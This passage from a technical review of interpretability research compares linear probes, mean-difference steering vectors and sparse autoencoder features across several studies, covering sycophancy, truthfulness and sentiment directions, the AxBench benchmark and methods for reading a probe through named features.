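In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) got a more ambiguous list of top-scoring texts for sycophancy. They used 450 questions in which a user gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks the model to choose answer A or B. In each of three open models, they computed a direction as the average difference between the activation at the letter that agrees with the user and the activation at the letter that doesn't. The agreeing answer was A exactly half the time, so any difference due to the letters themselves cancels out. They then scored the models' training datasets on these directions, averaging over all the tokens of each response.

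The highest-scoring datasets tended to be about personas. Their texts contained words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun" and described named people such as "Mr. Johnson", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. A reader who didn't know the label might have described the direction as "cheerful writing about people". Flattery is usually cheerful, so the direction could represent either sycophancy or just this style of writing. Yang and colleagues repeated the extraction with 300 other questions and got directions with cosines of 0.89 to 0.96 with the first ones. This agreement rules out noise but not an effect of the format, because the new questions had the same biography-and-opinion format. Scoring cheerful texts in which nobody has an opinion to agree with would help distinguish sycophancy from cheerfulness.

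Sycophancy was similarly hard to interpret in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). The paper used directions for eight traits to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. All eight directions had perfect AUROCs on held-out examples. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets on every fact, but the paper describes sycophancy as the hardest trait to read as a clean sign of misalignment.

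### Why some lists were readable

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Directions | Examples for each | Texts or images ranked | Control | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1–2 of each kind | Broad web text | None reported | Nothing they could interpret |
| Emotions, Gemma (Hollowell) | 1,200 stories | Broad text and chats | Random directions, for token type only | Often emotional passages, but not for "desperate" or "surprised" |
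| Image concepts (Kim and colleagues) | As few as 30 images | One class of images | Retraining, for effect on a class | Concepts or close associates, such as pinstripes |
| Attention probes (EleutherAI) | Varies by dataset | The probe's own kind of data | None reported | Sometimes a clear pattern |
| Harmful compliance (Xiao and Aranguri) | 150 prompts | Preference data | Retraining without top or random items | Harmful requests with the wrong answer preferred |
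| Sycophancy (Yang and colleagues) | 450 questions | Training datasets | Second set of questions, steering | Cheerful texts about people |

The number of examples used to make a direction best matches whether people could read it. Directions made from one or two examples were unreadable, while people could usually learn something from those made from 30 or more. But 1,200 examples weren't enough for "desperate", and none of these studies both varied the number of examples and had people read the results.

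Removing confounds probably also helped, though nobody has measured by how much. All of Hollowell's top passages come from cleaned directions, so we can't tell whether passages from uncleaned directions would have looked worse. The CEO and sycophancy lists suggest that a list can be readable despite a confound. A confound may even make a list easier to read, since pinstripes are easier to spot than seniority, but the obvious name for the direction then differs from its label.

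Lists also tend to be readable when the training examples closely match the ranked texts. Xiao and Aranguri found the clearest pattern when they compared differences between responses with other differences between responses. But even random directions can have coherent lists in a narrow collection, as in the BERT experiment. Success on one class of images is therefore weaker evidence than success on broad text would be.

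The studies directly test two claims. Hollowell used random directions as a comparison and found that emotion directions pick out meaningful words somewhat more often than chance. Xiao and Aranguri used retraining to show that the top of their list contained many of the items responsible for the behaviour. Neither experiment explains why the 2024 directions were unreadable. Hollowell has released the prompts and scripts for regenerating the stories, so someone could refit each emotion direction from 1, 10, 100 and 1,200 stories, with and without the cleaning step. They could then show the top passages to people who don't know which emotion they are looking for.

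## What happens when a probe direction is added to activations

Steering tests whether the model's later layers respond to a direction, which a list of top-activating texts can't show. In most comparisons so far, the directions that classify best have steered worse than the plain mean difference. How much worse depends on the concept, the model and the prompt. Probes can detect some properties that nobody has managed to steer.

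### Adding the vector, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more positive reviews and has a direction w for positive sentiment, scaled to length 1. She picks a layer, often one near the middle, and gives the model the start of a review. When the computation reaches that layer, she replaces the activation h at the last token with

h + a‖h‖w

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength. She makes the same change at each token the model writes afterwards.

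Sadeghi and Becker use this formula, multiplying by ‖h‖ because activations differ so much in length between models. At the layers they used, the typical length was about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so adding a vector of length 1 would be a sizeable change in LLaMA and a negligible one in Gemma. With the formula, a = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation in any model. The models still differed in sensitivity, and a = 0.01 disturbed Gemma about as much as a = 0.1 disturbed LLaMA and Qwen.

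Geometry suggests why strong steering produces nonsense. If w is perpendicular to h, a push with a = 0.1 leaves the new activation almost parallel to the old one, with a cosine of 0.995. The cosine falls to 0.71 at a = 1 and 0.10 at a = 10. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so at a = 10 the later layers receive nearly the same vector at every token, with very little information about the text. That is probably why extreme multiples made Claude 3 Sonnet repeat a single token. Quality can drop well before that point, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites two earlier studies in which strong steering made the text worse.

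### Comparing directions at the same side effect

One direction can look stronger than another just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same side effect, which they measure on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They record the model's predictions for the next token after each sentence, with and without steering, and compute

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(v) × log(p₀(v) / p(v))

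The sum runs over all tokens v, where p₀ is the normal probability and p is the steered one. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats, and it is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities. If the model gave two tokens a 50% chance each and steering changed this to 52.5% and 47.5%, K would be 0.00125.

At small strengths, the effect on the target grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while the side effect, K, grows with the square of the strength. Suppose that at the same strength, direction A raises the log-odds of a positive word by 0.6 with K = 0.008, and direction B raises them by 0.4 with K = 0.002. Halving A's strength lowers its K to 0.002 but also lowers its effect to 0.3. B is therefore the better direction, because it raises the log-odds more at the same K.

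Sadeghi and Becker added each direction at six strengths and interpolated to a common K of between 0.0013 and 0.0028, depending on the model and concept. This is mild steering, close to the 52.5% example. As they acknowledge, an equal K on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance on other prompts, and they didn't measure it over longer generated text.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

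Their directions came from the family described earlier, in which a small λ gives the covariance-adjusted probe and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They tested the directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false reference answers. They computed the directions from 408 questions and steered on the other 409. The steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood difference between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was". Here the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

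Steering with the mean difference had a moderate effect. It made the true answer 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely as before relative to the best false one, and it multiplied the odds of a positive word by 1.8 to 2.3. The last two columns below compare the direction at λ = τ with the mean difference, where 1 means equally strong:

| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
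|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In every row, the best direction for steering is closer to the mean difference than the best direction for classification is. The probes near λ = τ classified much better than the mean difference, but for truthfulness they steered only 21–64% as strongly.

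The results for sentiment were less clear-cut. The best sentiment probe, which was at 3τ in two of the models, steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect). A direction between that probe and the mean difference steered 27–56% better than the mean difference.

However, much of this depended on the texts used to compute the directions. Sadeghi and Becker had computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on the shorter prompts. When they used the shorter prompts for both, the direction at λ = τ steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference. The advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. LLaMA's 22% no longer describes the direction that classifies best, because its best probe had moved to 32τ.

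They ran a similar check for truthfulness, where the original steering prompt included an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. In Gemma, removing that instruction reversed the order at λ = τ, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. In all six cases, the best range for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing was. This is the reliable result, and I wouldn't expect any particular ratio in the table to hold in another setup.

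Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten layers of each model, and the ordering held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference barely steered the model. They counted the ordering as holding even if the two best ranges overlapped, but this happened in only 4 of the 59.

The sweep also shows that a probe can classify well at a layer where steering has little effect. At layer 10 of LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946, and adding the mean-difference direction raised the answer margin by 0.455 nats. At layer 28, the AUROC was still 0.937, but steering raised the margin by only 0.011 nats, with a larger side effect than at the middle layer. Late layers evidently still contain the information, but changing it there has little effect on the answer.

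### Why the best probe steers weakly

Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns offers a possible explanation. A good probe gives weight to coordinates that only help to cancel noise, and there is no obvious reason why changing those coordinates would produce the concept. Sadeghi and Becker turned this into a prediction by assuming that the model responds only to the part of the added vector that lies along the mean difference.

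The best probes had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, so most of the push was in other directions. They also disturbed neutral text somewhat less, which allowed a push 1.3–1.5 times as large for the same K. For example, a probe with a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as large has a predicted effect 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 times that of the mean difference.

This rule predicted the shape of the curves well, with correlations of 0.91–1.00 between predicted and measured effects. Its predictions of effect size were less accurate. For truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicted 0.38 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Gemma, but the measured values were 0.21 and 0.64. For sentiment at λ = τ, its predictions were too low in all three models, so some of the push outside the mean difference must also contribute to the effect.

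The clearest example is Gemma, where the mean difference classified truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) and sentiment (0.63) only slightly better than chance but still steered both. Someone choosing steering directions by AUROC would have rejected it.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. Rescaling a coordinate changes a mean difference and a probe weight in opposite ways, so the two need different conversions. When Gemma's mean differences were converted as vectors to add to activations, they steered LLaMA and Qwen 62–81% as strongly as those models' own mean differences. When the same vectors were converted as probe weights, the steering effect was close to zero or slightly negative.

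All of these directions come from a formula rather than training, and a probe trained on fewer examples than the activations have coordinates can learn a different direction. The study covers only these three models, and it computes and tests its truthfulness directions on a single dataset. It measures changes in probability, which may not change the model's answer.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests trained probes, using the model Llama-2-7B and people's birth years. It takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and another about someone born in the 1980s, then copies the second activation's component along a direction v into the first:

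h₁ + (v·h₂ − v·h₁)v

If the model uses v for birth year, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The second person's activation determines the size of the change, so there is no strength to tune. For comparison, the researchers also trained a direction to make this swap work. According to the paper's subtitle, unregularized probes "favor intervention-unfaithful features", meaning features that predict the label but don't change the output as they should. This fits the results from the λ family, since a penalty on the weights keeps a trained probe closer to the mean difference.

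### Earlier comparisons

The advantage of mean differences was already familiar in 2023. Li and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), steered a model towards truthful answers by changing the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They trained a probe on each head, kept the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted each one's output by

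α × σ × w

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along w. Measuring strength in standard deviations helps to keep the push within the range the model normally produces. Li and colleagues considered both the probe's weights and the mean difference for w, and Sadeghi and Becker cite their work as evidence that the mean difference can steer better. Choosing heads by probe accuracy is a little risky, though, because the information at layer 28 of LLaMA was easy to read and almost useless for steering.

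Marks and Tegmark published a direct comparison in *The Geometry of Truth* the same year. They gave LLaMA-2 models statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked whether each was true or false. At the end of each statement, they added a truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means that the model's answers didn't change, and 1 means that it treated false statements as confidently true as real ones, or the reverse. The first number in each cell below is for turning false into true, and the second for turning true into false:

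| Direction made from | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

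The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean differences steered the 13-billion-parameter model far better. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression sometimes did slightly better.

Part of the gap may come from how Marks and Tegmark scaled the vectors. They chose each vector's length so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score on that probe to the average true statement's score. For the mean difference, that vector is Δμ itself. For any other direction w of length 1, it is (w·Δμ)w, which is shorter. If the cosine between w and Δμ were 0.4, the vector would be 0.4 times as long as Δμ, and its component along Δμ would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the full difference, which is close to the ratio of 0.13 to 0.77 in the first row. Logistic regression might have done less badly if the vectors had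 been scaled to have equal side effects.

The last row is unusual because its directions separate likely text from unlikely text and were found without truth labels. Adding the mean-difference direction still shifted both models toward treating false statements as true, with a score of about 0.7 in each. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because likely statements in the Spanish set are usually true as well (the correlation is 0.95). A direction can therefore pass a steering test for truth even when "truth" is the wrong label for it.

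*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoided the choice of strength by reflecting each activation to the other side of the average:

h becomes h − 2(w·(h − μ))w

where μ is the average activation in the probe's training data and w has length 1. An activation that scored 3 above the average then scores 3 below it. In tests on 300 examples each, the mean difference again affected the model's output most. The effect was fairly small in the middle layers, though, where the mean-difference probe itself was most robust.

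The third comparison from that year, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, came from a summer research programme. It proposed judging a direction by its use in classifying texts, steering the model, and removing the concept from the model's activations. One participant later recalled that linear probes had been great at classification but mostly fitted spurious correlations, and that steering or removal with their directions didn't work. The participant also recalled that mean differences had worked for both classification and steering. Although this is a recollection rather than a measurement, it agrees with the other results.

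### Directions for being right

Two studies from 2026 found signals of correct reasoning that were easy to read but did not help steer the model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model combines six given numbers step by step to reach a target, and can go back when it reaches a dead end. For example, given the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75.

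Probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors trained specifically to make a correct final answer more likely. On 256 test problems at the attention heads, the best results were very small:

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
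|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Trained for correct answers | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Trying other layers, strengths and positions didn't help, and steering more often mainly spoiled more answers. The vectors did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

The mean difference failed too, so this isn't just another case of a filter steering worse than a pattern. A simpler explanation is that the same vector can't provide the right correction for every problem. Adding it might make the model more cautious or more willing to go back, but the vector contains no information about whether to multiply 10 by 50 or 6 by 75. A probe only has to detect that something has gone wrong, which is much easier than fixing it.

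In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found much the same in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer to a logic question would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with only 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Some of the signal came from the difficulty of the question, but the probe still scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time.

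Steering along probe-derived directions didn't improve the answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, where pushing the needle doesn't fill the tank. The paper limits this result to the methods, steering strengths and sample sizes tested, and it covers only one family of models.

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with trivia questions shows what a vector can do instead. They steered towards "unknown", using the direction that mostly separates questions the model declines from ones it answers correctly. They then looked at questions the model had got wrong, and called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated it when asked again and confident if it nearly always did. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" answers, in percentage points:

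| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen | 30 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma | 18 | 2 | 1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text, so the larger rise in the first column isn't just a result of disturbing the model. On questions that the models got wrong but could sometimes answer correctly, steering with the vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of errors in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, but nothing suggests that the vector helped the models recall facts.

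In Qwen and Gemma, adding the probe's direction produced about as many refusals on uncertain errors as adding the mean difference. In LLaMA it produced fewer (32 points against 44). The disadvantage of probe directions therefore varies with the concept and can be close to zero.

### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

A steering vector that makes a model more agreeable on average may do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested mean-difference steering on a wide range of behaviours and found it unreliable for many of them. It also tested steering with changes to the system prompt or the user's message, because a vector that works only with the prompt it came from has limited practical use.

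*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why steering vectors are unreliable, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was a mean difference computed from pairs of answers. Two properties of the training data predicted how reliably the vector would steer the model.

The better-known idea is to measure how closely the individual differences agree. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both pairs average to (1, 0), so the steering vectors are identical. But the cosine between the steering vector and each difference is 0.98 for the first behaviour and 0.45 for the second. For the second behaviour, the average leaves out most of what separates the two answers to any one question. Higher agreement predicted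 more reliable steering.

Steering also tends to be less reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlap heavily along the vector. This need not conflict with the Gemma result, where the mean difference steered well despite an AUROC of 0.60. The thesis compares behaviours within one model, all with mean-difference vectors, while Sadeghi and Becker compare different directions for the same concept. Separation may therefore help predict which behaviours can be steered without showing which direction to use.

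The thesis also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed similarly, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. So a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't mean that only one of them works. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, although a mixed set of training questions could also produce activation differences that point in different directions.

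### The 2024 failures were mean differences

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic computed their few-shot directions as mean differences instead of training classifiers. Mean differences usually steer best in these comparisons. The difference between filters, which steer badly, and patterns therefore can't explain the five steering failures, which include the directions for secrecy and sycophancy.

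Noise from having so few examples might make Anthropic's directions less effective. They came from one or two texts of each kind, whereas Sadeghi and Becker computed their mean differences from 2,944 answers and 1,000 reviews. In the earlier illustration, the difference between a single pair of texts had a cosine with the true difference of 0.11 if the texts were unrelated and 0.33 if they were closely matched. If the model responds only to the part along the true difference, getting the full effect would require adding about nine times as much of the direction for unrelated texts and three times as much for matched ones. If the noise also disturbs the model as much as the true direction does, K would be roughly 80 times as large for unrelated texts and 9 times as large for matched ones, and the text could become incoherent before the concept appeared.

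Noise can't always prevent steering, since the directions for gender bias and agreement did steer the model. Those concepts may shift the activations more than the others do, or their example texts may have been better matched. A confound could also have caused some of the failures. The agreement check from the thesis couldn't have revealed a problem, because a vector made from a single pair always has a cosine of exactly 1 with that pair's difference.

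## Whether sparse autoencoder features do better, and other ways to read a probe

Anthropic's 2024 comparison tested SAE features against directions made from one or two examples of each kind, so it didn't show how the directions would do with more data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 72 examples of each kind and 500 concepts per layer. There, the mean difference beat SAE features at both detecting concepts and steering the model.

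### Five hundred concepts and two tests

Wu and colleagues used two layers in each of two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Pretrained SAEs exist for these models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes labels that a language model wrote for the SAE features. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from those labels.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 positive examples by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 negative examples were answers the Gemma model had written to other instructions, without being asked to include the concept. Because different models wrote the two sets, a probe could partly learn to recognise GPT-4o mini's style. The evaluation data partly guards against this by including extra negative texts in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in the wrong sense. For example, if the concept were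 river banks, the text might be about a bank that lends money.

In the detection test, each method scored every token and combined the scores into one for the passage. In the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of the direction while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

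3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
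| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the trained probe were equally good at detection, but the probe steered less than half as well. This agrees with the earlier comparisons of steering directions, which covered only two or three concepts, whereas this result is an average over hundreds.

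The mean difference's lead over SAE features is less impressive. It won 58.7% of the head-to-head steering comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, and in the later layer of the larger model the scores were almost the same (0.158 and 0.140). Both scores are also very low. The average would be higher, at 0.24, if 16% of the answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result. Templeton and colleagues considered only concepts for which feature steering had already worked, whereas Wu and colleagues took labels from a list without checking whether the features could steer anything. The models and SAEs also differed. But AxBench shows that features have no general advantage over the mean difference when it is computed from a reasonable number of examples.

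The detection scores need some caution. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the positive texts evidently contained giveaway words. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels are often skewed towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. An AUROC of 0.94 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a probe would detect secrecy well.

Choosing the SAE feature using the training examples instead of its label raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. For many concepts, then, the feature with the matching label wasn't the one that tracked the concept best. But the features that detected concepts better didn't steer the model any better, so choosing a feature by AUROC has the same weakness as choosing a probe by AUROC.

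### What happens when the concept is rare

Neither test asks anyone to name a direction from its top-activating examples. The nearest thing to it is a version of the detection test in which Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages, so that only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. They measured F1, which is high only if most of the passages that the method flags are relevant and it also flags most of the relevant ones. These are the results for layer 10 of the smaller model:

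| Method | F1, half the passages relevant | F1, about 1% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.77 | 0.28 |

The highest-scoring passages would therefore probably have included more relevant ones for the mean difference or the probe than for the SAE feature. This is mildly encouraging for reading probes made from 72 examples of each kind. But many concepts are much rarer than 1% in web text, and the passages looked like the training data, so a list from a broad corpus could be much worse.

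### Training one direction for both jobs

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 method looks for a direction w that can both detect and steer a concept. During training, it computes w·h for every token, sets negative scores to zero and averages the k highest scores in the text. It then adds that average times w to the activations and adjusts w to make the model more likely to produce the positive examples. A penalty pushes the other tokens' scores towards zero.

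The resulting ReFT-r1 directions detected concepts about as well as the mean difference and steered more than twice as well. So for many of these concepts, a single direction can both detect and steer, but ordinary probe training isn't designed to find one. The penalty also gives the direction something like an SAE feature's "off" state, which would make ReFT-r1 directions good candidates for testing whether a direction can be read from its top-activating examples.

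### The 2026 reply

*AxBench* tested SAE features using labels written by a language model, and those labels may have been the problem. *Steering LLMs?* replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, the method computes the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predicts the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. It scores these predictions against the real tags with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. It then drops rare tags, as well as features that seem to have little influence on the output, and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

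With these pairs, steering in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA had scored about 0.6 in that model, while SAE features had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the two layers, so the improvement is roughly threefold or more. The improvement varied between forums, and prompting still did better.

Several things changed at once, including the layers, the SAEs and the steering method (clamping instead of adding a fixed vector). But when the researchers tried 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, which suggests that better features and labels account for most of the gain. Leaving out the check on a feature's influence made only a modest difference. Wu and colleagues describe choosing AxBench's steering strength separately for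 every concept, although the reply criticizes AxBench for using a single strength for all features.

The reply's comparison with simple baselines doesn't fully support its full title, which claims that SAEs can outperform them. The reply takes its LoRA and mean-difference scores from AxBench's concepts and doesn't recompute them for the Stack Exchange tags. A tag like "baseball" is presumably easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags, so a mean difference might have improved just as much.

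Keeping only the 50 best pairs also favours features, much as Anthropic's choice of cases did. The result shows how well an SAE's clearest features steer, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a direction for that concept, whether or not the SAE has a clear feature for it. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

The published outputs show that steering can correct a label. Asked for a text drawing of a house while the "training" feature was active, the model built one out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave it 0 for including the concept, but a person might conclude that the feature stands for strength training rather than training in general. With the "ornithology" feature active, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge again gave 0, so some of the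 low scores in this kind of test are the judge's mistakes.

### Probes that read features

SAE features can also help with reading a probe, instead of competing with it. Four methods are available besides reading top-activating examples:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAE features | Labelled texts and an SAE | A weight for each named feature |
| Decomposition | A finished direction and an SAE | A short sum of named features |
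| Vocabulary projection | A finished direction | Tokens that the direction favours or disfavours |
| Activation oracle | A vector and a question | An answer in words |

In the first method, the researcher runs each labelled text through the model and the SAE, then fits the probe to the feature strengths f instead of the coordinates of h:

score = sum over features i of β_i × f_i

Each weight β_i belongs to a feature with its own label and top-activating examples, so a person can check the features with the largest weights for any that the probe shouldn't rely on.

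Such probes can classify well. Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained them on activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE had about 512,000 features. For each passage, they recorded every feature's highest activation on any token (max-pooling). They then ranked the features by how much their averages differed between the two classes and fitted logistic regression to the top ones. Using about 1,000 features worked best.

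These probes beat probes on raw activations, but when the researchers could use more computation, they got the best results without an SAE. They asked the model a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the activations that followed the question.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to SAEs. According to Tillman and Mossing, two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found little or no benefit from SAE-based classifiers in a variety of settings unless the classifiers used max-pooling. Both studies also found benefits from attention probes, which weigh all the tokens in a passage but don't use an SAE.

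Much of the apparent advantage may therefore come from looking at the whole passage. If a threat appears in the third sentence of a long message, a max-pooled feature for threats keeps its full strength, while a probe on the last token can use only what the model's attention has carried forward. Max-pooling suits features better than raw coordinates because a feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether something occurred anywhere in the passage.

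An informal experiment with Gemma 2 2B gives an example of the feature labels a person would read. It used 64 pairs of sentences, one about AI or computers and the other about people doing something similar. A penalty on the probe's weights left 82 of roughly 16,000 features. The feature with the largest weight was labelled as references to innovation and technology, and several others near the top were about software. One of the larger negative weights was on a feature for fortune cookies and superstitions.

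In an ordinary probe, nobody would have noticed the fortune cookies, but noticing them doesn't explain why the probe gave that feature weight. The weight might be an accident of having only 128 sentences, the feature's label might be wrong, or the feature might help cancel noise in another one. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns applies here too, because fitting a classifier to named features still produces a filter. The experimenter interpreted the probe as having learned roughly "technology minus emotion and superstition", which treats every negative weight as part of the concept.

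An accidental weight should change or disappear if one refits the probe on other examples. If a suspicious feature keeps its weight, one can remove the feature and check whether the AUROC falls on texts unlike the training data. When two features are near-duplicates, a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may keep one and drop the other almost at random, so a missing feature is poor evidence that the probe ignores its concept.

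It would also be a mistake to use the list to explain an ordinary probe with the same training labels. For an active feature, f_i is e_i·h plus a constant, where e_i is the vector that the SAE uses to detect the feature. The probe's effective weights on h are therefore

sum over active features i of β_i × e_i

and these change from token to token as features switch on and off. An ordinary probe has the same weights everywhere and may depend on different properties of the text, even if the two probes agree on most examples.

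The steering vector for a feature probe is the sum of the features' output directions d_i, weighted by β_i. *Steering LLMs?* also uses output directions to steer with single features, citing Haufe and colleagues. The directions d_i, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation, are better candidates than the filters e_i for what the model itself represents.

### Writing a direction as a sum of features

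Decomposition starts from a direction that already exists and looks for a few features whose directions add up to it:

w ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

The labels of those features then serve as a description of w. Running w through the SAE as if it were an activation is the obvious way to find the features, but it can give badly wrong results.

Suppose that e·h is 10 on ordinary text and 14 when a feature's concept is present, and that the SAE subtracts 10 and sets negative results to zero. The feature's strength is then 0 on ordinary text and 4 when the concept is present. Now let w be an activation with the concept minus one without it. Then e·w is only 4, and 4 − 10 is negative, so the feature's strength is 0 even though w contains only the difference made by the concept. Multiplying w by 5 gives 20 − 10 = 10, and the feature appears. The SAE's description of w therefore depends on the length of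 w as well as its direction.

The SAE also can't give a feature a negative strength. A direction made by subtracting lukewarm compliments from gushing ones may well include "minus understatement", which the SAE would either leave out or approximate with unrelated features.

To avoid the first problem, researchers can bypass the SAE's way of computing feature strengths and use an algorithm such as gradient pursuit to search its dictionary for the combination of feature directions closest to w. To avoid the second, they can run the positive and negative examples through the SAE separately and subtract one set of feature strengths from the other. The best check on either approach is to rebuild the vector from the chosen features alone and see whether it still steers the model.

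Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried this with two existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. One was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". On the last token of "Anger", the most active feature made up only 16% of the total feature strength, but its top-activating examples and the tokens it promoted were clearly about anger. Adding this feature alone produced more angry vocabulary than adding the original vector, when both did the same damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. The feature seems to have been the useful part of this vector, and the rest mostly made it less effective.

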